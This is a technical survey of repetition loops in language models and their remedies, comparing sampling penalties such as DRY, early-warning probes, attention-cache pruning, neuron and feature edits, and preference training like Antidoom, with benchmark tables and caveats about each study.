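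Formatting has to repeat, so DRY stops matching at "sequence breakers", which by default are the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. It also never penalises the breakers themselves. On structured prompts, DRY penalised a token required by the format at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

The breakers also cap the penalty. If a model keeps writing the line "Constellation: Volans", the colon and the line break keep every match so short that DRY never applies, no matter how many times the line repeats. In general, if the longest run of tokens between breakers has length $g$, the penalty cannot exceed $\lambda b^{g-1-a}$.

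Chen and Wang tested this cap by inserting a colon at regular intervals into repeated 24-token passages. The table pools the eleven models' results for passages that had locked under top-p alone.

| Tokens between colons | Largest possible DRY penalty | Passages still locked under DRY |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 387 of 387 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 249 of 407 |
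| 8 | 13.1 | 1 of 415 |
| 12 | 123 | 0 of 412 |

With semicolons inserted, which are not breakers, DRY broke the loop in all 2,843 passages. The same limit appeared in ordinary generation, where 199 loops occurred across six models with DRY switched on, and none had more than seven tokens between breakers. This weakness matters because these models loop most in structured text, where breakers are densest. DRY can also push a model from one loop into another. In four of the test runs, the number of loops with at most five tokens between breakers rose from 70 to 83 with DRY on.

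### Counting the copies

Removing the breakers eliminates the loops but damages the format. The share of valid JSON fell from 31% to 18% for Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and Wang instead add a second penalty that ignores breakers and counts copies. For each candidate token, it counts how often the same 24 tokens have preceded that same candidate within the last 4,096 tokens. If this has happened $c$ times, with $c$ at least 2, the candidate loses

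$$d = 0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$$

The penalty therefore rises from 0.8 to 2.4, 7.2, 21.6 and 64.8. No token in the tests could have required a penalty above 37.6, so six earlier occurrences were always enough.

The next table combines results from five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, each of which generated 360 structured outputs. A loop here means a span of at least four tokens that occurs at least five times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens in total.

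| Sampler | Outputs with a loop (of 1,800) | Loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Adding the count term to DRY cut the number of outputs with a loop from 167 to 34. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining loops typically ended after five or six copies, just past the point where the detector starts to flag them.

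DRY also lowers accuracy in mathematics. The table shows the results for MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy with recommended settings | Change with DRY | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 points | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 points | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 points | −0.2 |
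| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 points | −1.0 |

A derivation has to repeat its own expressions, and DRY penalizes a repeat once it is only a few tokens long. With DRY on, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) in one problem but then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its final answer. In many other problems, it ran out of tokens before answering.

Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a compressed Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their model was much larger than Qwen3-4B, GSM8K is easier than MATH-500, and their DRY looked back over only 1,024 tokens. When Chen and Wang used the same look-back for MATH-500, Qwen3-4B's loss shrank, but only to 9.2 points. Perhaps larger models can more easily find another way to write the same step, but neither study tested a small and a large model on the same hard problems.

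DRY also suppresses repetition that users ask for. On twelve tasks such as copying a sentence five times, success fell from over 90% to about 10%. When a task required the same note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided DRY's match but made the copies wrong. The count term alone recovered about half of the lost successes in a stricter copying test. The count term alone is better for reasoning and copying, but DRY with the count term produced more distinct list items for four of the five models.

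### Warning before the first copy

All of these penalties take effect only after text has repeated. An earlier alarm would let the software stop or redirect the model before repeated text enters the context. The detector in *Circular Reasoning* often raised an alarm before the first exact repetition, but it also raised many false alarms.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. They generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts with Apertus 8B (a Swiss open model), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that reached the 4,096-token limit and marked the onset of each loop, and people checked its labels in the test data. The onset is the first token of the first copy, before anything has visibly repeated.

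The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at one layer after every token. They trained it to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before the loop's onset, and set its threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate set would trigger one. For comparison, they calculated how well random alarms would do under the same 5% limit.

| Model | First alarm before the onset | Median time of first alarm | Random alarms before the onset |
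|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% of loops | 172 tokens before | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 137 tokens before | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 108 tokens after | 17% |

The percentages cover only loops that triggered an alarm at some point, which is nearly all loops for the probes but only about a third for random alarms. Rules that look for repeated text or unusual confidence warned only slightly more often than chance, or less often, because both signs appear only after the loop has begun.

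Loops are partly predictable in two of the three models. Training extra weights in the layers below the probe raised the rate to 72% for Apertus and 39% for Mistral, but then the software has to run part of the model twice. The rate also depends on the type of prompt, and fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral on programming and medical questions, which the probes had not seen in training. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a normal response would have ended, so the probes may partly be measuring length.

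AUROC, a standard score for detectors, does not reflect these differences. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random looping response above a random healthy one, and every probe in the table scored above 0.99. But a rule that raises an alarm only when the response reaches the limit scored even higher on two of the models, even though its alarm always comes too late to stop the loop.

False alarms matter more than the 5% limit suggests, because most responses are healthy. Of 1,000 Apertus responses to the kinds of prompts used in training, about 32 loop. The probe would flag all 32, but also about 54 healthy ones. Any action the alarm triggers automatically therefore has to do little harm to healthy responses.

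### Pruning the attention cache

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) waits until a loop has started, then removes the repeated text from the model's key-value cache. This cache stores information about each earlier token, which a transformer's attention heads use at every step. In a loop, some heads attend mainly to the repeated text at the end. Software that saves memory by keeping only the most attended tokens can make this worse, because it keeps the copies and discards everything else.

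LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- A standard compression program shrinks the text to less than 12% of its size.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for several steps in a row.

LoopGuard acts only if at least two signs are present and the repetition persists. It then rebuilds the cache from the first 32 tokens, an even sample of the distant context and some recent tokens, leaving out the repeated blocks. The repeated blocks stay in the output, but the model can no longer attend to them. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text.

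Xu, Wu and colleagues tested it with greedy decoding on two small models and two sets of prompts designed to cause loops. (They call these sets LoopBench too, but they have nothing to do with the puzzles and calculations of the same name.)

| Model and task | Loop rate with the full cache | Loop rate with LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, extracting data as JSON | 100% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, extracting data as JSON | 100% | 1.7% |
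| Qwen3-1.7B, repeated drafting and correcting | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, repeated drafting and correcting | 94.7% | 2.3% |

The average output shrank from about 2,500 tokens, the limit, to between 1,300 and 1,500. Timing mattered, since pruning the cache constantly still left a loop rate of 79.8% and acting on the confidence signal alone left 35.4%. The full version pruned 4.8 times per output on average, so one pruning was usually not enough to prevent further loops.

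These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. An output counts as a loop only if it has few distinct tokens, compresses well and runs almost to the limit. LoopGuard monitors the first two measures with the same thresholds. An output that repeats for 1,000 tokens and then stops would not count. The loop test results also don't show whether the extracted data were correct. In a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored slightly higher than the full cache (53.6 against 50.5), but answers in that test are usually a few words long and LoopGuard never acts in the first 64 tokens.

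### What the model writes after it escapes

Stopping a loop saves computing time and gives the model another chance to finish, but it doesn't supply any information the model lacks. For example, if a penalty rules out Volans on line 60 of the constellation list, the model may write Vulpecula instead, which is correct the first time it appears. The model has still skipped about forty constellations that come earlier in the alphabet, and the penalty does not direct it back to them. The remaining lines will probably contain other repeats or invented names.

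Roush and colleagues tested whether preventing loops also improves the text. They forced eight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters to write texts of 16,000 tokens, and another model graded the quality from 1 to 10. With most samplers, 95% to 100% of the texts ended in a loop. Adding DRY reduced this to between 27% and 38% and made the texts more varied, but the average grade changed by at most 0.2 points.

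Escaping loops helped somewhat on the structured prompts. With DRY and the count term, no loop reached the limit, and the share of requested items rose from 34% to 38% for Qwen3-4B and from 66% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the remaining repetition was inexact. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs that had no exact loop but in which more than half of the lines were near-copies rose from 8.9% with DRY alone to 12.2% with both, although repetitive outputs became rarer overall. Penalties for exact matches are even less effective against self-correction loops, because the wording keeps changing.

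Sometimes a loop prevents a model from solving a problem it has the knowledge to solve. Roush and colleagues tested six reasoning models on recent contest problems. The models solved 30.6% with greedy decoding, which often ended in loops, and about 40% when sampling from a small set of likely tokens. However, the sampled runs could take a different path from the start, which is easier than recovering once the context is full of repeated text.

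When the model lacks the knowledge it needs, an alarm could trigger a handover to a stronger model. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, for instance, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped far more often than its teacher model. The handover should probably come early, because a context full of confused reasoning might get the stronger model stuck too. De Negri and colleagues have not yet used their probes to trigger any intervention.

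## Editing the components that sustain a loop

A penalty changes which token the sampler picks, but the model still gives the repeated text a high probability. Some researchers have therefore looked for the parts of the network that produce this high probability, in order to weaken them.

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and adds something to the list of numbers that represents it. An MLP neuron computes a single number from the list, its activation $a_n$, and multiplies it by a fixed set of output weights $\mathbf{w}_n$. The MLP then adds up the results:

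$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_n a_n \mathbf{w}_n$$

If a neuron pushes the model towards repetition, setting its activation or its output weights to zero should make loops rarer.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared the average activation in the last 30 tokens before the second copy of the repeated text began with the average in the next 30 tokens. Only a few neurons became much more active, and the activation of those with the largest increases kept rising as the repetition continued. The last layer contained the most of these "repetition neurons", with a second cluster in the middle layers.

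A neuron can respond to repetition without causing it, so Hiraoka and Inui also changed the neurons' activations. Setting them to zero from the start of the second copy reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, more than zeroing random neurons did. Raising the activations made ordinary texts repetitive more often than the same change to random neurons. In one case, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began to copy text from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying in general, not just repetition of the most recent word.

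But models also need to copy. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ten solved examples and asked it to judge whether new strings followed a pattern, as "X H X H" does. Zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition in generated text by up to 40%, but it also lowered the share of patterned strings that the model recognised by 38 to 68 percentage points. Zeroing 250 in the middle layers also reduced repetition, and lowered recognition by at most 7 points. Translation quality fell by less than 1 BLEU point with the middle-layer neurons zeroed, compared with 4 to 12 points for the late ones.

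### Features in place of neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to change one behaviour without affecting others. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity $\mathbf{x}$ from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

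Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength, which is zero for most features. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity, or weaken it by subtracting one.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) amplified features one at a time in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a measure of how many words recur. On questions that ask for lists, amplifying all the repetition features in layer 29 of Llama raised the score from 0.25 to 0.66, while amplifying the same number of other features raised it only to 0.27.

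That comparison is partly circular, because Yao and colleagues selected the features for having this effect. Deactivating them is a better test, and it lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.18. On simple factual questions, where the model repeated itself less to begin with, the score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14.

Features do not cleanly separate harmful repetition from useful repetition either. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Qwen3-8B that were much more active at the last occurrence of a repeated token than at its first. Amplifying these features caused repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. But they were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied the options of a multiple-choice question. Deng and colleagues therefore used the features to generate bad examples for reinforcement learning, rather than training the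 model to suppress them.

### Choosing an edit for Gemma 4

These experiments mostly changed activations while the model was running. Lazaridis and colleagues instead changed the weights permanently, so the edited model needs no special software. They gave four Gemma 4 models eight prompts asking for lists of the episodes of *Firefly*, the episodes of *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, the Marvel films, the noble gases, the constellations, the US presidents and the EU member states. Each model answered every prompt with eight random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in sampling), with reasoning on and off, for 128 runs per model.

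For each model, the researchers took one run that had ended in a loop and looked for the layers that mattered. They set the output of each layer's attention or MLP to zero in turn, and recorded how the probability of the loop's next token changed. Within a promising layer, they then scored all the neurons at once. If $t$ is the loop's next token and $a_n(i)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, the score is

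$$\Delta_n = -\sum_i a_n(i)\, \frac{\partial \log P(t)}{\partial a_n(i)}$$

The derivative measures how much a small increase in the activation would raise the log-probability of $t$. Multiplying it by the activation and reversing the sign estimates how the log-probability would change if the neuron contributed nothing. Suppose a neuron is active at only one position, with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3. Its score is −0.6, so removing it should multiply the probability of the loop token by about $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. Neurons with negative scores make the loop token more likely, and those with positive scores make it less likely.

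The researchers used this estimate only to choose candidates. They then edited the weights and generated complete answers to see whether the loops disappeared. They tried setting a neuron's output weights to zero, making them larger or smaller, and reversing their sign, which turns a push towards the loop into a push away from it.

The 26B model needed a different method because it is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 128 small MLPs, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers looked for experts that the router picked much more often once a loop had begun. The router picked three experts for fewer than 6% of tokens before the loop and for over 60% inside it. The edit disables these three.

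| Model | Selected edit | Loops with reasoning on (of 64) | Loops with reasoning off (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons, one reversed and one amplified | 6 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| E4B | 3 neurons set to zero | 6 → 0 | 8 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts disabled | 6 → 2 | 4 → 1 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 13 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

In E2B, reversing a single neuron removed all 13 loops but lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 2.6 points. A slightly weaker reversal, combined with amplifying a neuron in a later layer threefold, also removed the loops and lowered none of the five benchmark scores by more than 0.74 points. Setting the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in the same layer to zero left four loops, each on a different constellation, so other neurons could evidently sustain them.

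The 31B edit combines the top 1,000 neurons from a *Firefly* loop with the top 100 from a loop about *The Wire*, and 38 neurons are in both groups. Removing only neurons that ranked highly for both shows worked poorly, leaving 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs. Different loops in the same model therefore seem to depend on partly different neurons. The larger size of the 31B edit does not prove that big models always need bigger edits, because the search was not exhaustive.

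### New runs and random edits

The researchers chose the edits that worked best on these prompts and seeds, so the table overstates how well they work. For a fairer test, they tried the same edits with new seeds, reworded versions of four prompts, and two new prompts that asked for the US states and the chemical elements. Across the four models, the number of loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs.

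They also made five random edits to each model, which matched the selected edit in kind, size and layers but changed different neurons or experts. If a random edit works as well as the selected one, the scoring method is no better than choosing at random.

| Model | Loops before (of 96) | Loops after (of 96) | Did the edit beat all five random ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | only with reasoning off |
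| E4B | 18 | 2 | yes, in both modes |
| 26B | 9 | 6 | no |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | only with reasoning on |

E4B provides the clearest case for a targeted effect. With reasoning on, it looped in 19% of runs before the edit, 13% on average after random edits and 4% after the selected one. In the 26B model, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance. (The 31B model did not loop in these runs with reasoning off, so there was nothing to improve.)

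All 46 original loops occurred on the reworded prompts. The two new prompts caused no loops before or after the edits, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Runs of the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, so the 384 runs provide less information than 384 independent runs would. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each model separately included zero.

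The single-neuron edit held up worst. It had removed every loop from E2B in the first test, but in the new runs it prevented five of the six loops and caused three new ones, leaving four. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), an earlier version of the study, answered "Yes". The question in the current title is *when* editing one neuron can fix loops, which fits the evidence better.

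The two-neuron edit can also do harm. With reasoning on, E2B had no loops to fix in the new runs. After the edit it looped once, and the number of answers that ended by themselves fell from 44 to 33 of 48. After the random edits, 88% of answers still ended by themselves, so the damage comes from changing these particular neurons, not from editing as such. The other three models completed about as many answers as before. On three benchmarks not used in the search, no model's score changed by more than chance could explain, but the margins of error were roughly 4 to 6 points.

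### Where a loop shows and where it can be stopped

In E2B, intervening worked best in layers before those that produced the loop token. In the constellation loop, the token "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", had a probability of 0.99997. Setting the MLP in layer 13 to zero cut this to 0.017, and removing the attention in layer 14 or the MLP in layer 15 brought it close to zero. But when the researchers removed loop-promoting neurons from a layer such as 15, the model settled on another constellation. The edit that worked was in layers 10 and 12, where removing components had almost no effect on the probability of "Scor".

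The key neuron in layer 10 changes the probability of the loop token by less than 0.0001 at any one position. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that this effect could build up over hundreds of tokens and lead the model into the loop.

The test may also have understated the neuron's effect, because it measured probabilities when the model was already almost certain. At a probability of 0.99997, the odds in favour of "Scor" are about 33,000 to 1. An intervention that cut these odds to a quarter would lower the probability by only 0.00009. Before the loop, when several names are still plausible, the same change in odds could easily alter which name the model writes.

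The neuron rankings are unreliable too. The researchers repeated the scoring on six loops each from E4B and the 31B model, and the layer with the strongest signal never matched the one they had edited. The rank correlation between neuron scores for pairs of loops on the same prompt averaged 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in the 31B model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 21% in the 31B model. E4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so chance would give an overlap of about 1%, which means the scores contain some information. They are still far too unstable to identify a fixed "loop circuit", and the researchers do not claim to have found one.

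### Loops in the largest model

When asked for every episode of *The Wire*, the 31B model looped in five of eight runs with reasoning on and in none with reasoning off. E2B and E4B did not loop on this prompt in either mode, so size alone does not remove the failure. The smaller models may have written down wrong titles without checking them, which the detector would not detect because it does not test accuracy.

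Some of the 31B model's other loops may be false alarms. Five of its 13 came from the constellation prompt, where the harmless "(none)" checks can trigger the detector. With a 4,000-token limit, the original model wrote such a check and then a complete list in five of eight runs. The edited model did this in only one, and in the others it skipped the check and didn't settle on an answer. Part of the apparent drop in loops may therefore come from the edited model skipping a useful check.

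A more general problem appears in longer runs. The next table shows the outcomes of 48 runs per setting on three difficult prompts, with reasoning on and limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. "Loops" includes list collapse, and the penalty is a repetition penalty of 1.15.

| Model | Loops | Self-correction until the limit | Ended by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
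| 26B, original with penalty | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited with penalty | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, original with penalty | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited with penalty | 7 | 19 | 22 |

Without the penalty, the edits led to fewer loops, but fewer answers ended. The models kept correcting themselves instead, probably because they still couldn't produce the correct titles. In E2B and E4B, by contrast, at least 46 of 48 long runs ended by themselves in every setting.

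The researchers also tried to edit the self-correction itself by disabling experts that were active during long bouts of it in the 26B model. The model then looped on the Pokémon list in five of eight runs, although it had never done so before. It may use some of the same experts for ordinary checking.

### A penalty that broke code

In the long runs, the penalty of 1.15 helped both original models finish more often than the edit did. But a stronger penalty can do serious damage. The usual repetition penalty applies to any token that has already appeared in the context. It divides the token's score by a fixed number if the score is positive and multiplies it by that number if the score is negative. At 1.3, a score of 20 drops to 15.4, which is enough to make a token that was 100 times less probable equally probable. At 1.15, the score drops to 17.4, which does the same for a token that was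 about 14 times less probable.

A long program has to reuse the same commands, so Lazaridis and colleagues asked E4B to write one in Rust. At a penalty of 1.3, 22 of 30 attempts ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of these contained broken code. In one, the model switched from the command `writeln!` to `writable!`, which does not exist. Refusals also contained errors, such as "I cannot help with thus".

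With a penalty of 1.15, and with no penalty, all 30 programs passed the researchers' check, which looked for invented or garbled code but did not test whether the programs worked. The edited E4B also passed every time without a penalty. The 31B model passed every time at all three settings, perhaps because it favours the correct command by a wider margin. The test used only one prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 might still cause errors in other code.

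### Weight edits and preference training

Lazaridis and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on 400 new prompts to see whether editing works outside Gemma. They compared an edit that reverses 100 neurons in layer 12 with Liquid AI's final token preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop begins.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, Lazaridis detector | Loops, Liquid AI detector | Answers that ended by themselves |
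|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 181 | 95 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 42 | 104 | 166 |
| Preference training, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 189 |

Preference training was much better at preventing loops than the edit, which also caused 34 previously clean outputs to loop under Liquid AI's rule. But the two methods were closer in how many answers they brought to an end. Of the 181 outputs that had originally looped, 113 still ran to the length limit after preference training, either because the answer was long or because the model kept correcting itself without repeating the exact text.

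The training also had to stop early. When the researchers trained on all the data, 23 to 26 loops remained, depending on the detector, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 15%. The version they stopped early scored 90%, and the edited model scored 95%.

A smaller test on Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking was inconclusive. Across nine runs, zeroing 100 neurons reduced the number of loops from four to one, but one of five random edits did equally well.

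On E4B, by contrast, the three-neuron edit worked better than preference training. The edit reduced the number of loops from 18 of 96 to two, while preference training prevented four loops but caused four others, leaving the total at 18. Preference training may have failed on E4B because it had only 2,080 training pairs, whereas the same procedure had produced 20,000 for Qwen.

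## Training a model not to enter loops

Lazaridis and colleagues compared their weight edits with a recent attempt to use preference training to stop a model from repeating itself. Older methods penalise repetition wherever it occurs in a text, while several newer ones focus on the point where a loop begins.

### Penalising repetition everywhere

Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, also lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains. If $x_t$ is the correct next token and $C_t$ is the set of all earlier tokens except $x_t$, the loss at that position is

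$$-\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an earlier token adds 1.15 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.05 if the probability is 0.1. A second version also has the model write continuations and penalises the sequences repeated within them.

Xu and colleagues, who had measured self-reinforcement, tried to reverse it with a method called DITTO, which they describe in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence until it filled the model's input, then trained the model to give each token a lower probability in each new copy. If $p_n$ is a token's probability in copy $n$, the loss is

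$$-\log\big(1 - |\,p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}|\big)$$

The loss is smallest when $p_n = \lambda p_{n-1}$, where $p_n$ is the probability of a repeated token at its $n$th occurrence. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a probability that starts at 0.8 should fall to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1. Half of the training used ordinary text, so that the model would still repeat names and set phrases where it needed to.

The table shows the results for greedy decoding on Wikipedia text.

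| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

Unlikelihood training with sequences removed the most repetition, but the model's continuations usually had little to do with the opening text. Human judges preferred DITTO's continuations in 65% of comparisons. When Xu and colleagues measured self-reinforcement again on the trained models, the probability of a repeated sentence still rose with almost every copy after unlikelihood training, but fell quickly after DITTO. Unlikelihood training therefore seems to make loops rarer without removing the mechanism that sustains them.

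### Why the start of a loop matters

Both methods change the model's probabilities at many positions, most of which have nothing to do with starting a loop. An experiment in *FOCUS & RePAIR* suggests that changing two tokens is often enough to prevent a loop. The researchers generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and selected those dominated by one repeated phrase. Where the first repetition began, they replaced two tokens with other highly probable ones and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling.

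The greedy result is more informative because sampling draws tokens at random, so a second attempt might have avoided many of the loops even without the replacements. Under greedy decoding, the two replacements prevented about 60% of the loops.

During generation, software can't reliably tell when a loop is about to begin, but in training the whole looping output is already available, so the start is easy to find.

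### Antidoom, step by step

Liquid AI published a method of this kind, Antidoom, in July 2026. It uses final token preference optimization, which *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced to stop models from overusing certain words. Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. The technique trains the model to prefer other names, such as Nadia or Freya, after text such as "Once upon a time, Princess".

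Antidoom does the same for tokens that begin a loop:

1. Run the model at a low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops.
2. Find the outputs that loop, and mark the first token of the second copy. This is the rejected token.
3. Look up which other tokens the model ranked highly at that position. Discard very short ones and stray symbols, and keep up to 20 as alternatives.
4. Reduce the share of examples that involve the most common tokens.
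5. Train the model to prefer the alternatives at that one position, and stop early.

The fourth step is necessary because a few ordinary words start many loops. In about 20,000 loops from an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" was the first token in 11.4%, "So" in 4.5%, "Alternatively" in 3.2% and "Wait" in 2.6%. A model that learned to avoid these words everywhere would reason worse, since "Wait" often introduces a useful check.

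Suppose a model has written "Wait, let me check the sum again. It is 18." and is about to repeat it. The second "Wait" is the rejected token, and "So" and "Therefore" are the alternatives. The scores in the table are invented, and only four tokens have a real chance of being chosen.

| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (rejected) | 10 | 64.4% | 8.5 | 13.6% |
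| So (alternative) | 9 | 23.7% | 10 | 60.9% |
| Therefore (alternative) | 8 | 8.7% | 9 | 22.4% |
| Line break (neither) | 7 | 3.2% | 7 | 3.0% |

The main part of the loss depends on each alternative's lead over the rejected token, $\Delta_c$, which is the difference between their scores. Training aims for a lead of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\big(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

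If $m$ is 2, "So" starts with a lead of −1 and has the full weight of 1. After training, its lead is 1.5 and its weight is 0.25. The weight reaches zero at a lead of 2, so training stops pushing that alternative further ahead. Using several alternatives makes it less likely that one of them becomes the next overused word.

Two more terms keep the scores close to their original values. They let the scores of "Wait", "So" and "Therefore" change somewhat but penalize changes to the rest of the vocabulary more heavily. Both terms compare scores rather than probabilities, because a token's probability can change even when its score doesn't. The line break, for example, has the same score as before but a slightly lower probability, because the other scores changed. A penalty on probabilities would push the model to correct this drop unnecessarily.

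Training leaves the original weights fixed and changes only an adapter, a set of small additional matrices that developers can later merge into the model. For the early LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting the examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on a single GPU.

Liquid AI, the developer, reports that the loop rate of this model fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and coding prompts, and that the rate for Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%.

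Before training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better on benchmarks at higher temperatures, where it looped less. After training, both models did best close to greedy decoding and got worse as the temperature approached 1. So at least in these two models, a high temperature seems to have helped mainly by preventing loops rather than by helping the model explore more solutions.

### Trials by other developers

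Results from other groups are mixed. Lazaridis and colleagues found that the method worked well on Qwen3.5-4B but not on Gemma 4 E4B. *Jais 3* places the same kind of training between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The low loop rates of the finished Jais models reflect both the preference training and the reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much each contributed.

In the most detailed trial, *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, the developer jiguack trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,361 examples. The first published results were unreliable because 70 of the 100 test problems had also been used to produce training examples. jiguack withdrew those results and tested again on 153 MATH-500 problems that had not been used in training. The results below are for a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

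| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Original, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 | 63.4% | 12.4% |
| Trained | 68.0% | 19.6% or 26.8%, depending on the training recipe |
| Trained, with the penalty | 69.9% | 7.2% |

(The trained versions ran with a compressed attention cache, but compression made no difference to the original model's loop rate.)

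The penalty prevented more loops than training did, but training led to more correct answers. Training fixed 26 problems and broke 5, while the penalty fixed 21 and broke 10. According to jiguack, the penalty can stop the model from stating its conclusion, which is plausible because a conclusion usually repeats something from the reasoning.

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, training raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.9% and nearly halved the average output length. The loop rate fell from 57.5% to 34.0%. The model stopped looping on 46 problems but started looping on 10 others.

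Accuracy alone would not have shown all of the improvement. On 18 of the 153 problems, the original model found the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the limit. In one run, it returned to the same 228-word passage 71 times. These runs count as successes in grading, although they waste a lot of computing time.

The gain in accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two training runs with identical settings scored 66 and 72 on a test of 100 problems because of small numerical differences between runs on a GPU.

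### Rejecting a whole response

Before Antidoom, Liquid AI reduced looping in a smaller model with a broader method. Its January 2026 announcement, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, gives the loop rate on a set of representative prompts after each training stage.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Loop rate after the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | general text that includes worked reasoning | 15.74% |
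| Supervised fine-tuning | example responses with reasoning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | pairs of better and worse responses | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | its own attempts at problems with checkable answers | 0.36% |

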